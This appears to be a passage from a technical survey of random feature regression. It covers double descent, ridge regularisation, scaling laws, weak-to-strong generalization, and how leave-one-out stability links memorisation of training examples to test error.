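At p = n the feature matrix Φ is square and nearly singular, so fitting some patterns of labels takes very large weights. If such a pattern corresponds to a singular value of 0.01, fitting a label component of 0.1 takes a weight of 10. On a new input this weight multiplies features that are not small in that direction, so the prediction is far off. *The Slow Deterioration of the Generalization Error of the Random Feature Model* (2020) shows in numerical experiments near p = n that the smallest eigenvalue roughly follows the standard random-matrix prediction, which goes to zero at the threshold.

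The fit has to reproduce these patterns whether they come from noise or from the target, so the error diverges even without label noise (τ² = 0), when all of it is bias. Mei and Montanari stress this case because many machine learning tasks have almost noiseless labels, and an explanation of double descent that relied on label noise would not cover them. In linear regression on Gaussian inputs, only the variance diverges, so the peak does require noise.

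Whether the bias diverges depends on what the average is taken over. Mei and Montanari average over the label noise alone. Averaging over V and the training inputs as well gives a mean prediction of c·βᵀx and a squared bias of (1 − c)². In the ReLU example, this squared bias is 0.20 at p = n/3 and 0.021 at every p ≥ n, with no peak. The peak in test error then comes entirely from the variance, because each draw of V and the data leads to large errors in a different direction. *Bias-variance decomposition of overparameterized regression with random linear features* (2022) notes that published accounts disagree about whether the bias diverges. The total test error is the same under either definition.

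*Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) separates the variance due to the training sample, the random first layer and the label noise. The divergence comes from the interaction between the sample and the first layer, and averaging over samples removes it. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020) averages the predictions of ten RF models trained on the same data with independently drawn first layers. With n = d and signal as strong as the noise, averaging suppressed the peaks in the variance due to label noise and to the first layer. So a model at the threshold can predict badly even though the average of many such models predicts reasonably well.

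The peak also appears outside the proportional regime. In *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024) found double descent at n = p when n and p grow like powers of d other than the first.

### When a ridge penalty helps

A ridge penalty limits the large weights. In the direction with singular value 0.01, a penalty of 0.01 reduces the weight from 10 to about 0.1, while directions with singular values well above 0.1 hardly change. Even a weak penalty therefore greatly lowers the peak. In Mei and Montanari's scaling, λ = 0.001 with n = 3d adds only 0.003 to the built-in μ⋆² of 0.091. With this penalty, the error in the ReLU example at p = n falls from infinity to 0.58 without noise and to 2.05 with τ² = 0.5.

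With the best penalty at each width there is no peak at all. In the last column of the table the error falls from 0.658 to 0.186 without rising anywhere. Mei and Montanari found the same in the curves they computed for n = 10d and expect it to hold more generally, though they did not prove it. Double descent in this model is thus a consequence of using too little regularisation near the threshold. (Private training also avoids the peak, because it does not run until the labels fit exactly.)

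Far above the threshold the penalty matters much less, and beyond a certain signal strength the best choice is to add none. One can derive the point where this happens from the equivalent ridge regression on the raw inputs, whose penalty k equals μ⋆²/μ₁² and can only grow when one adds an explicit penalty. To find the best k, treat the direction of β as random. The labels, after subtracting the constant, have covariance F₁²XXᵀ/d + (τ² + F⋆²)I, and their covariance with the linear part at a new input is F₁²Xx/d. The best linear prediction multiplies the second by the inverse of the first, and dividing through by F₁² turns this into the same ridge regression with

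k = (τ² + F⋆²)/F₁² = 1/ρ,

where ρ is the signal-to-noise ratio. If 1/ρ is larger than μ⋆²/μ₁², adding a ridge penalty brings k up to its best value. If it is smaller, the built-in penalty is already too strong and any addition makes the error worse. The critical ratio is therefore

ρ⋆ = μ₁²/μ⋆²,

which is about 2.75 for ReLU and 13 for tanh. Mei and Montanari give a longer expression for ρ⋆ that contains n/d, but the ratio n/d cancels out.

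For a very wide ReLU model with n = 3d and F₁² = 1, the effect is large only when the noise is strong:

| Noise τ² | ρ | Error with no ridge | Error with best λ ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.64 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.189 | 0.186 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

In the first row, the model without a ridge does worse than predicting zero. In the last row, the ideal k is 0.1, which would give an error of 0.047, but with ReLU k cannot go below 0.363 unless λ is negative. With tanh, whose built-in penalty is 0.075, a small positive λ would bring k to the ideal value. Mei and Montanari proved that every activation with a large enough μ₁²/μ⋆² reaches the same minimum error once λ is tuned. A strongly curved activation thus does well without tuning when noise is moderate, but is at a disadvantage when there is very little noise.

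Their Proposition 5.2 has the inequalities reversed in the December 2020 version, so no penalty appears optimal when the signal is weak. The abstract and the proof in the same paper agree with the derivation above. The critical ratio holds only when p is much larger than n. At p = n, some penalty is better than none, however little noise there is.

### Simulations and exact interpolation

The formulas describe infinitely large models but are accurate even at modest sizes. Mei and Montanari trained ReLU models on noiseless linear data with n = 3d for several values of d, averaging 20 runs for each point. The measured errors closely matched the theoretical curve, including its peak, for both λ = 0.001 and λ = 10⁻⁸, which approximates λ = 0.

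They also tested the claim that the nonlinear part of the target acts like noise. With d = 100, n = 300 and again 20 runs per point, they compared three tasks:

- the target x₁, with label noise of variance 0.5;
- the target x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2, without noise;
- the target x₁ + x₁x₂/√2, without noise.

In all three tasks, noise and nonlinear power add up to 0.5. If the test error in the first task is measured against noisy labels, the formula predicts the same error for all three, and the simulated errors were very close. Applying the formula to the second and third tasks goes slightly beyond the theorem, which assumes that g is a random function with no preferred direction, because their targets are fixed functions of one or two coordinates.

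In another run at the same size, with λ = 0.001 and noise of variance 0.5, the training error fell steadily as p grew and was close to zero above the threshold. The squared length of θ, multiplied by p/d, rose up to the threshold and then fell, much as the test error did. Mei and Montanari suggest that this scaled quantity measures the model's complexity better than the number of parameters does.

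*Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) helps explain the good agreement at small sizes. It proves a general formula for the test error that holds at finite n and p, with a relative error of order 1/√n + 1/√p in typical cases. The result reproduces the earlier asymptotic formulas, but its assumptions do not yet cover inputs drawn from a sphere.

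These theorems do not cover the minimum-norm interpolator itself, which has λ = 0 at every size. Mei and Montanari conjecture that the formulas also hold for it, meaning that the two limits can be taken in either order. The conjecture would follow if the smallest eigenvalue of ΦΦᵀ/p stayed above some positive number as the sizes grew, since a small λ would then have a small effect at every size.

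Later work supports the conjecture without settling it:

- *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* includes a theorem for RF models that allows λ = 0 exactly, but n and p must differ by a factor that grows like a power of d. This excludes fixed ratios such as p = 2n, and with them the double descent curve.
- *Dimension free ridge regression* (2022) treats the exact interpolator in linear regression, by reducing it to the case λ > 0 when the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is large enough. The result is not stated for random features.
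- *Conditioning of Random Feature Matrices* (2021) does treat the exact interpolator of an RF model, but gives an upper bound on its error instead of the limiting value.

None of the three proves the formulas for the exact interpolator at a fixed ratio p/n. The evidence for that case is that the formulas closely match the simulations with λ = 10⁻⁸.

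## Choosing how data and width grow

The formula for the proportional regime treats n and p as fixed multiples of d. A real dataset has only one size, which is consistent with many growth rates. If d = 100 and n = 10,000, for example, n equals both 100d and d². A theorem that keeps n at 100d predicts that the model learns only the linear part of the target and that the rest acts as label noise. A theorem in which n grows like d² predicts that the model learns much of the quadratic part too. Both theorems are correct in their own limits, but they predict different errors for the same dataset.

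### The polynomial staircase

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) studies inputs spread evenly over a sphere in two extreme cases: unlimited data with p features, and unlimited width with n samples. In both cases, if the finite quantity (p or n) lies well between dˡ and dˡ⁺¹, the model fits the best polynomial of degree l, and its test error is the power of the target's higher-degree parts. With unlimited width, the error therefore drops when log n / log d is near 1, 2, 3 and so on, and is flat in between.

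They conjectured that when n and p are both finite, the smaller one determines the degree. *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) proved this for inputs on the sphere and for inputs where each coordinate is +1 or −1. Once p exceeds n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ > 0, the model does as well as one of unlimited width, so adding features barely changes the error. The theorem doesn't cover sizes close to a step or values of p close to n, where Hu and colleagues found the double descent peak.

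The steps come from the number of independent functions of each degree, which is roughly dᵏ/k! for degree k in d dimensions. By symmetry, these functions share the activation's degree-k power, μₖ², equally, so each has a weight of about μₖ²k!/dᵏ. The model learns a function once n times that function's weight is well above the built-in penalty, which is the total power of the parts it cannot yet learn. In the proportional regime that penalty is μ⋆². When n passes d², the quadratic part becomes learnable and drops out of the penalty.

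On a flat stretch, label noise no longer matters in the limit, and neither does the ridge penalty, provided it stays below a certain value. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that near-interpolation is then as good as any other choice of penalty, and that no other method based on a rotation-invariant kernel can do better. (Flat stretches also help private training, since an algorithm can extract less from each sample there at little cost in accuracy.)

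### Three steps at d = 100

Consider the target

f⋆(x) = x₁ + x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆.

The target's linear, quadratic and cubic parts each have a power of about 1, so predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 3. Plain ReLU has no cubic part, so the model could not learn the target's cubic part from any amount of data. The shifted version φ(u) = max(u − 0.5, 0), which Ghorbani and colleagues used in their simulations, avoids this problem.

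The general formula of Defilippis and colleagues gives the error at finite sizes. Suppose the model is very wide and has no ridge penalty, and let wₖ be the weight of the k-th function in a list of independent functions with power 1. On average the model reproduces a share

sₖ = wₖ/(wₖ + κ)

of that function, where κ is the number that makes all the shares add up to n. Each sample thus pays for one function, or for small shares of many. If the target has coefficient bₖ on function k and the label noise has variance τ², the test error is

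(Σ bₖ²(1 − sₖ)² + τ²S) / (1 − S), with S = (1/n) Σ sₖ².

For the shifted ReLU on the sphere, a case that the proof does not yet cover, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Part | Independent functions | Power in φ | Samples needed to learn 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 0.095 | 740 |
| Quadratic | 5,049 | 0.062 | 14,300 |
| Cubic | 171,600 | 0.005 | 2.5 million |

The cubic part needs many more samples than it has functions because this activation has more power in degrees four and above (0.008) than in degree three. Those higher-degree functions take up about 2.3 million of the 2.5 million shares, although the target contains none of them.

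The test error without label noise falls as follows:

| n | Linear share | Quadratic share | Cubic share | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42% | 1% | 0% | 2.86 |
| 1,000 | 93% | 14% | 0% | 2.15 |
| 3,000 | 98% | 42% | 0% | 1.99 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 84% | 1% | 1.58 |
| 30,000 | 100% | 96% | 5% | 1.09 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 99% | 19% | 0.74 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 76% | 0.06 |

The first flat stretch is visible between 1,000 and 3,000 samples. The model already learns much of the quadratic part there, but the parts it has not learned disturb the fit and cancel most of the gain. The second stretch, near an error of 1, is hardly flat, and a clean staircase would need a much larger d.

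The proportional formula predicts 2.84 at n = 100 and 2.19 at n = 1,000, close to the values in the table. At n = 10,000 it predicts 2.02 instead of 1.58. So for d = 100, treating n as a multiple of d is safe up to about 1,000 samples but misleading at 10,000.

The number of features limits the model in the same way. Ghorbani and colleagues fitted RF models with the shifted ReLU to a purely quadratic target, for d between 20 and 100. The models did no better than a constant prediction, as the theorem implies for p well below d².

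### Data with a decaying spectrum

Inputs on a sphere vary equally in all d directions, but photographs vary mostly along a few, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. The number of pixels is therefore a poor guide to how much data a task needs. Defilippis and colleagues call the relative growth rates of n, p and d "fundamentally artificial" and leave d out of their formula, which requires only the weights wₖ and the coefficients bₖ. Both can be estimated from data. They tested the formula on 300 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and the predicted errors closely matched the simulated ones as p varied.

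The formula also covers finite widths, through a pair of coupled equations. It becomes simple again with unlimited data, where the shares add up to p instead of n and the error is Σ bₖ²(1 − sₖ).

To get a power law for the error, assume power laws for the data:

wₖ = k^(−α) and bₖ² = k^(−1−2αr), with α > 1 and r > 0.

A large α means that the weights fall quickly, and a large r means that the target consists mostly of functions with large weights. The share sₖ is close to 1 as long as wₖ is well above κ and close to 0 when it is well below, so the model in effect learns the first K functions, where K^(−α) = κ. What it misses has power

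Σ_{k>K} k^(−1−2αr) ≈ K^(−2αr)/(2αr).

Fitting K coefficients to n noisy labels adds an error of about τ²K/n. A larger K reduces the missing part but increases this error.

A very wide model without a ridge penalty has K of about n, so the noise term stays constant and the error stops falling, however much data one adds. A ridge penalty lowers K. The two terms are of equal order when K = n^(1/(1+2αr)), and the error then falls like

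n^(−2αr/(1+2αr)).

With α = 2 and r = 1/2, the error falls like n^(−2/3), so ten times the data divides it by about 4.6. If the labels have no noise, K can stay at n and the error falls like n^(−2), so ten times the data divides it by 100. The exponents stop improving at r = 1 because the penalty also slightly shrinks the functions with the largest weights. For r up to 1, no method can guarantee a better exponent for noisy labels over this class of targets.

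Defilippis and colleagues also found the smallest width that reaches the best exponent. For α = 2 and r = 1/2, this width is of order n^(1/3), whereas the best earlier bound required n^(2/3). For a million samples, ignoring constants, that is 100 features instead of 10,000. A model with a tuned ridge penalty can therefore learn at the best rate without being overparameterised, though extra features do no harm.

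With unlimited data, the error falls with the width p as p^(−2αr) when r is at most 1/2, the same exponent as for noise-free samples. Beyond r = 1/2, the exponent for width stays at α while the one for noise-free samples keeps rising to 2α, so increasing the width reduces the error more slowly than adding noise-free samples.

### Rare features and unequal exponents

Rare features, by contrast, make error fall more slowly with data than with width. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (Sous and Winer, 2026) studies inputs in which most coordinates are zero most of the time, as when each coordinate represents a medical term that seldom appears in a text. Coordinate j is nonzero with probability j^(−1−s), and its size is then j^(−(1+t)/2), so its variance is j^(−2−s−t). The target is linear and gives all coordinates weights of similar size. The model applies a frozen random matrix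 without an activation function and trains a linear readout.

With p features and plenty of data, the model captures roughly the first p coordinates, and the variance of the remaining coordinates gives an error of order p^(−(1+s+t)). With n samples and plenty of features, the model can learn only about coordinates that appear in the training set. Coordinate j appears about n·j^(−1−s) times, which falls below one when j exceeds n^(1/(1+s)), so the error is of order n^(−(1+s+t)/(1+s)). For s = 1 and t = 0.3, the error scales as p^(−2.3) in the first case and n^(−1.15) in the second.

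In that case, 10,000 samples contain only about 177 different nonzero coordinates. This model is linear in its input, so its training features span at most that many dimensions, and the double descent peak moves from p = 10,000 to about p = 177.

Sous and Winer also trained a readout on frozen ReLU features, with the same s and t. On the sparse data, the fitted exponent for the error was about 1.5 as p varied and about 1.2 as n varied. On a comparison dataset without sparsity, it was about 1.5 in both cases. The asymmetry remains with ReLU features but is much smaller than in the linear model, and the test covers only one choice of s and t.

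Studies of language models vary the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, and fit power laws to the loss. According to Sous and Winer's summary, Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that N and D should grow in proportion when the compute budget C is proportional to ND. If the loss behaves like N^(−a) + D^(−b), the best N grows like C^(b/(a+b)), so proportional growth suggests that a and b are nearly equal. With the exponents of the sparse model, N would grow like C^(1/(2+s)). This is C^(1/3) for s = 1, which does not fit the finding, and C^0.45 for s = 0.2, which would be hard to tell from the C^0.5 of proportional growth.

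Rare features could thus explain a modest gap between the two exponents in language models, but the proportional rule is not evidence for them. The comparison is also loose, because all layers of a language model are trained, often for only a few passes over the data, while the formulas describe a readout trained to completion. Sous and Winer note that training with few passes may partly or entirely hide the effect of sparsity.

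### A student that beats its teacher

The same calculations apply to weak-to-strong training, in which a strong student model learns from the labels of a weaker teacher. In 2023, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2 model, and the student outperformed its teacher. The RF model shows how this can happen even though the student is trained without true labels.

In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fit a teacher to n samples with noisy labels, then fit a student to fresh inputs labelled by the teacher. Under the power laws above, a very wide teacher with too small a ridge penalty fits about n functions, and its error does not fall as n grows. A student with a stronger penalty or fewer features can copy just the first K of those functions and avoid most of the noise, which is spread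 over the others. With α = 2 and r = 1/2, the right K is of order 100 for a million samples, and the student's error falls like n^(−2/3). The student needs at least about as many labelled inputs as the teacher had.

The teacher in this example is weak only because it is poorly regularised, and it may well have more features than the student. If the teacher's width and ridge penalty are already the best for its data, no student can improve the exponent. A student can also gain when the labels have no noise, but only if it is wider than the teacher and r exceeds 1/2. The student then removes errors caused by the teacher's random draw of features.

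Wu and colleagues checked these cases in simulations with 20,000-dimensional Gaussian features. The error of a badly regularised teacher stayed flat while a well-tuned student reached the best possible exponent, and no student improved on the exponent of a well-tuned teacher. Their proof bounds only the absolute gap between the formula and the true student error, so where that error becomes very small, the predicted exponent rests partly on a conjecture and the simulations.

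*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a teacher limited only by its width, with p features and unlimited true data without noise. The infinitely wide student learns from the teacher's predictions by gradient descent with early stopping. Under suitable conditions, the student's error is on the order of the teacher's error squared.

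The square comes from splitting the teacher's error into bias and scatter. Let the target have power 1 and a single degree k, and let ε be the teacher's error. The teacher reproduces a share 1 − ε of the target on average over random draws of its features, which leaves a squared bias of ε². The remaining ε − ε² is scatter that changes from draw to draw and lies mostly in functions with smaller weights than the target's. Gradient descent learns functions with large weights first, so a student that stops after learning degree k but before learning the scatter has an error of order ε². With p = d³ and a quadratic target, the teacher's error is of order 1/d and the student's is of order 1/d². If training continues indefinitely, the student reproduces the teacher completely, including the scatter, and loses this gain.

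This quadratic gain requires the following:

- The target has a single degree k, and the activation contains that degree. For ReLU, k must be 1 or even.
- The teacher can learn the target, so p grows faster than dᵏ.
- The student is much wider than the teacher. The calculation takes its width to be infinite.
- Training stops at the right time, which depends on k.

The result also assumes that the random features behave like Gaussian ones in these formulas. Oliveira and Paquette did not prove this for ReLU, but simulations with d = 8, 16 and 28 agreed closely with the predictions. Within the formulas, no activation, target or stopping time gives an order better than the square.

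Their teacher makes the best use of its p features, but the student still outperforms it by a factor that is a power of d. This does not contradict Wu and colleagues, because they allow the teacher's width to be tuned as well as its ridge penalty.

The student's gain over the teacher can be smaller when the target mixes degrees. Suppose a quadratic target also has a degree-four part with power of order 1/d, and the teacher has d³ features. The teacher cannot learn the degree-four part, so its labels contain almost no information about that part, and the best student improves on the teacher's error by at most a constant factor. With d⁵ features, the teacher can learn both parts. If the degree-four part then has power of order d⁻⁵, the teacher's error is of order d⁻³ and the best student's is of order d⁻⁵, which is larger than the d⁻⁶ that squaring the teacher's error would give. By the time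 the student has learned the small degree-four part, it has also begun to copy the degree-four errors that the teacher made while fitting the quadratic part.

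## Measuring how much of one training example is remembered

We can measure how much a model remembers of one training example by training it again without that example and comparing the two models. In the RF model, this comparison has an exact formula, which relates the memory of a single example to the test error, the model's error on new inputs.

### Removing one sample

Let f be the model trained on all n samples, and let f₋ᵢ be the model trained without sample i, whose input is xᵢ and whose label is yᵢ. The leave-one-out stability with respect to this sample is

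Sᵢ(x) = f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x),

the change that the sample makes to the output at x. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, proved that for an exact fit this change is a multiple of the change at xᵢ itself:

Sᵢ(x) = F(x, xᵢ) · Sᵢ(xᵢ).

They call F the feature alignment between x and xᵢ.

The identity follows from the geometry of the minimum-norm solution. Let θ₋ᵢ be the parameters of f₋ᵢ. Both θ* and θ₋ᵢ fit the other n − 1 samples exactly, so their difference is perpendicular to the feature vectors of those samples. Both are also combinations of training feature vectors, because gradient descent from zero moves in no other direction. Only one direction meets both conditions, namely the part of φ(Vxᵢ) that is perpendicular to the features of all the other samples. Call this part Pφ(Vxᵢ), so that θ* − θ₋ᵢ = t·Pφ(Vxᵢ) for some number t. Multiplying by φ(Vx) gives Sᵢ(x),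 multiplying by φ(Vxᵢ) gives Sᵢ(xᵢ), and t cancels in the ratio:

F(x, xᵢ) = φ(Vx)ᵀPφ(Vxᵢ) / ‖Pφ(Vxᵢ)‖².

F does not depend on the labels, and the argument works for any fixed features. F is also the i-th entry of φ(Vx)ᵀΦ⁺, which is the weight of yᵢ in the prediction at x.

In the earlier example with two samples and three features, the first sample has features (1, 0, 1) and label 3, and the second has features (0, 1, 1) and label 0. Without the first sample, the shortest fit is θ = 0, so S₁ at the first sample is 3 − 0 = 3. The part of (1, 0, 1) perpendicular to (0, 1, 1) is (1, −½, ½), with squared length 1.5. The new input with features (0, 0, 2) therefore has alignment 1/1.5 = 2/3 with the first sample. The identity gives a change of 2/3 × 3 = 2, which matches the change in the model's prediction from 0 without the first sample to 2 with it.

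Sᵢ(xᵢ) equals the i-th entry of K⁻¹Y divided by the i-th diagonal entry of K⁻¹, where K = ΦΦᵀ as before, so measuring it for every sample does not require training n extra models. In the example, this is 2 divided by 2/3, which is again 3.

An exact fit has f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, so

Sᵢ(xᵢ) = yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ).

The right-hand side is the error of f₋ᵢ on an input outside its training set. The average of its square over random samples is the test error R of a model trained on n − 1 samples. Every interpolating model fits its training labels exactly, but one that generalises well would have predicted most of those labels anyway. Unlike the test errors computed earlier, R includes the label noise, so for a very wide ReLU model with n = 3d and noise variance 0.5, R is 0.189 + 0.5 = 0.689.

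### Reading a label off an irrelevant background

Suppose each input consists of an object, which determines the label, and a background that is independent of both. The background makes up a share α of the coordinates. Let x̃ᵢ be the training input xᵢ with its object replaced by a new, unrelated one and its background unchanged. If the output at x̃ᵢ still correlates with the original label yᵢ, the model has memorised which label went with that background. This matters for privacy because someone who knows the harmless part of a record could use it to extract the rest. Bombari and Mondelli mention language models that complete a sentence about a named person with that person's address.

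Assume for now that the alignment between x̃ᵢ and xᵢ is close to some constant γ for every sample. Then

f(x̃ᵢ) = f₋ᵢ(x̃ᵢ) + γ(yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ)).

The first term is independent of yᵢ, since f₋ᵢ was trained without sample i and x̃ᵢ contains only its background. Any covariance with yᵢ must come from the second term, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits it:

Cov(f(x̃ᵢ), yᵢ) = γ Cov(yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ), yᵢ) ≤ γ √R √Var(yᵢ).

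This is an upper bound, so a low test error rules out strong memorisation of the background, but a high test error does not prove that any has occurred. Improving generalisation reduces R, which lowers the bound on memorisation.

A similar calculation shows that the output at x̃ᵢ predicts yᵢ with a mean squared error of at least Var(yᵢ) − 2γ√R√Var(yᵢ), whereas always guessing the average label gives Var(yᵢ). With γ = 0.3, R = 0.25 and labels of variance 1, the background could reduce the error from 1 to 0.7 at best.

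The formulas for the proportional regime show how loose the covariance bound is. The model reproduces a share c of the linear part of the target on average, so the covariance is

γ((1 − c)F₁² + F⋆² + τ²).

For a very wide ReLU model with n = 3d and a linear target of power 1, the covariance is 0.145γ without label noise, and the bound is 0.167γ. With label noise of variance τ² = 0.5, the covariance rises to 0.645γ and the bound to 1.02γ. Noise contributes so much because the other samples cannot help predict it. More data reduces 1 − c but does not change τ².

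#### How large the alignment is

Bombari and Mondelli proved that the alignment does settle at a constant γ when p grows faster than n but more slowly than d², up to logarithmic factors. They assume an activation that is not linear and has bounded slope, and inputs without heavy tails. The constant is at most 1 and, up to a vanishing term, at least

(μ₂²α² + μ₃²α³ + …) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + μ₃² + …).

The powers of α appear because x̃ᵢ and xᵢ have a correlation of about α, so the degree-l parts of their features overlap by μₗ²αˡ. The projection P removes whatever the other samples can reproduce. When n is far below d², they can reproduce the constant part and some or all of the linear part, but almost nothing of higher degree. The result is a lower bound because the proof leaves out any remaining linear overlap, which cannot be negative, and keeps the full linear power μ₁² in the denominator.

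If n is also much larger than d, the other samples reproduce nearly all of the linear part, so it drops out of the denominator as well. The alignment is then the same sum divided by μ⋆².

For ReLU with α = 0.25, the sum is 0.0050 and the denominator is 0.341, so the lower bound is 0.015. With α = 0.5 the sum is 0.0203 and the bound is 0.060. The table compares ReLU with two polynomial activations that Bombari and Mondelli used in experiments:

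| Activation | Lower bound, α = 0.25 | Lower bound, α = 0.5 | Value for n ≫ d, α = 0.25 | Value for n ≫ d, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.055 | 0.224 |
| He₁ + He₂ | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.250 |
| He₁ + He₄ | 0.002 | 0.031 | 0.004 | 0.063 |

Doubling the background's share multiplies the alignment by about four when the curved part of the activation is mostly quadratic, and by 16 when it is purely of degree four. High-degree activations respond mainly to inputs that are nearly identical, so a shared background has less effect on them. (The polynomials have unbounded slope, so strictly the theorem does not cover them.)

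At n = 3d the other samples leave a share 1 − c = 0.145 of the linear part unexplained. Adding it back for ReLU with α = 0.5 gives

γ = (0.0203 + 0.145 · 0.25 · 0.5) / (0.091 + 0.145 · 0.25) ≈ 0.30,

five times the lower bound. The covariance between the label and the output on the background is then about 0.04 without label noise and 0.20 with noise of variance 0.5.

### Experiments with noise borders

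Bombari and Mondelli first trained RF models with 100,000 features on Gaussian inputs with d = 1,000, labelled by the sign of a linear function of the object part. They then queried each model with the backgrounds from its own training set and counted how often the sign of the output matched the original label. Guessing would be right half the time. As the number of samples grew, test accuracy rose and accuracy on the backgrounds fell. Changing α or the activation did not affect test accuracy, but accuracy on the backgrounds was higher for α = 0.5 than for α = 0.25, and higher for He₁ + He₂ than for He₁ + He₄, as the lower bound suggests.

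In the image experiments, each image had a border of random noise, 10 pixels wide for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10, and ReLU models were trained on two classes. At query time, the models received only the border, with all other pixels set to zero. This differs slightly from the theory, which places a new object inside the border. More training data again raised test accuracy and lowered accuracy on the border-only queries.

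They also analysed the neural tangent kernel (NTK) model, which replaces a two-layer network by its linear approximation around the initial weights. There the alignment has an exact limit,

γ = α(μ′₁²α + μ′₂²α² + …) / (μ′₁² + μ′₂² + …),

where the μ′ₗ are the Hermite coefficients of the activation's derivative. If the derivative is He₀ + He₁, then γ = α², and if it is He₀ + He₇, then γ = α⁸. For α = 0.5 these are 0.25 and 0.004. Models with the second activation memorised the borders less, both on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and ships.

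The two accuracies also moved in opposite directions for fully connected networks, small convolutional networks and two ResNets, all trained in every layer on ten-class image data. The identity does not apply to these networks, because their features change when a sample is removed, so the experiments support the general link between memorisation and generalisation but do not test the formula for γ. They also vary the number of samples, which affects more than the test error, so they cannot show that better generalisation by itself reduces memorisation.

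### Backgrounds that help to predict the label

When the background is correlated with the object, as blue water is with boats, a model may rely on the background even for new images, without having memorised any single training image. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) measure this reliance in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, using the same covariance but on fresh samples. They find that linear regression with more samples than coordinates and no ridge penalty does not rely on the background on average, but adding a ridge penalty makes it do so.

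For example, suppose each background coordinate has a correlation of 0.5 with one object coordinate, and the target is a linear function of the object with power 1. With an effective penalty of 0.5, their formula gives a covariance of 0.0625. Spreading weight over correlated coordinates makes the penalty term smaller, so some weight moves from the object to the background. They also proved that the covariance is still rising with the penalty strength at the value that gives the lowest test error. A model with a somewhat weaker penalty would therefore rely less on the background but predict slightly worse on ordinary test data. They extended the analysis to the RF model, whose built-in penalty has the same effect.

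Memorising individual examples can make a model rely more on spurious features. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) studies a linear classifier whose inputs contain a core feature, a spurious feature that agrees with most labels, and noise specific to each example. When the noise is negligible, the classifier learns to use only the core feature. With enough noise coordinates, it follows the spurious feature on new inputs. Gradient descent learns the spurious feature first and can then fit the exceptions through their noise, which leaves little training error to push the classifier towards the core feature.

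### Storing exceptions to a rule

In some tasks a model should memorise. English past tenses mostly follow a rule, but "went" has to be learned separately. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study this at the level of a whole training set. Inputs are Gaussian and labels are +1 or −1. A fraction 1 − η of the labels follow a rule, the sign of a fixed linear function of the input. The remaining fraction η are facts, with labels chosen by coin flip. (The paper writes ε for η.)

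During training, facts are indistinguishable from label noise, but the model should return the arbitrary label of every fact in the training set as well as apply the rule to new inputs. Facts require memorisation because the other samples contain no information about their labels, and leave-one-out stability reflects this. For a very wide ReLU model with η = 0.1 and n about 2.2d, the average squared effect Sᵢ(xᵢ)² is 0.62 for a sample that follows the rule and 1.53 for a fact.

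A very wide RF model can learn the rule through its linear fit and store the facts in narrow spikes at the training points. A linear model cannot do both well, because it has only the weights that express the rule. As the ridge penalty goes to zero, the wide RF model stores all the facts with any nonlinear activation, whatever the ratio n/d.

The ratio μ⋆²/μ₁², the built-in penalty on the linear fit, sets the balance. The best total penalty is again the ratio of noise to signal in the labels. The linear part of the labels has power 2(1 − η)²/π, and everything else acts as noise, so the ideal value is

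π/(2(1 − η)²) − 1.

Farné and colleagues derived the same ideal penalty by minimising the classification error. It is 0.57 without facts, 0.94 for η = 0.1 and 1.45 for η = 0.2, and it does not depend on the amount of data. If the activation's built-in penalty is below the ideal, as with ReLU's 0.363 for η = 0.1, adding an explicit ridge improves the rule but flattens the spikes. If the built-in penalty is above the ideal, the model keeps all the facts but learns the rule less well than it could. An activation whose built-in penalty equals the ideal achieves both the best rule error and perfect recall.

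Their closed formulas give the following errors for η = 0.1 and n ≈ 2.2d. The activation erf is S-shaped, similar to tanh, and has a built-in penalty of 0.095. Guessing would get half the facts wrong.

| Model | Rule error, no ridge | Facts wrong, no ridge | Rule error, best ridge for the rule | Facts wrong, same ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 22.9% | 19.6% | 20.8% | 24.4% |
| erf | 22.1% | 0% | 20.8% | 16.7% |
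| ReLU | 21.2% | 0% | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| Matched activation | 20.8% | 0% | 20.8% | 0% |

Storing every fact raises the ReLU model's error on the rule by only 0.4 percentage points. Even the best possible method, which knows how the data were generated, has a rule error of 20.1%. With more data, that method's error falls like d/n, while the error of every kernel method with squared loss falls like √(d/n). Ten times the data thus divides the first error by ten and the second by about three. The slower rate holds with or without a ridge, so memorisation does not cause it. With the hinge loss, the numerical results suggest the same slower rate, but no single activation gives both the lowest rule error and perfect recall.

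The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which does not give a full proof. In simulations with d = 3,000 and 60 repetitions, the errors closely matched the predictions, and two different kernels with the same μ₁ and μ⋆ gave matching results.

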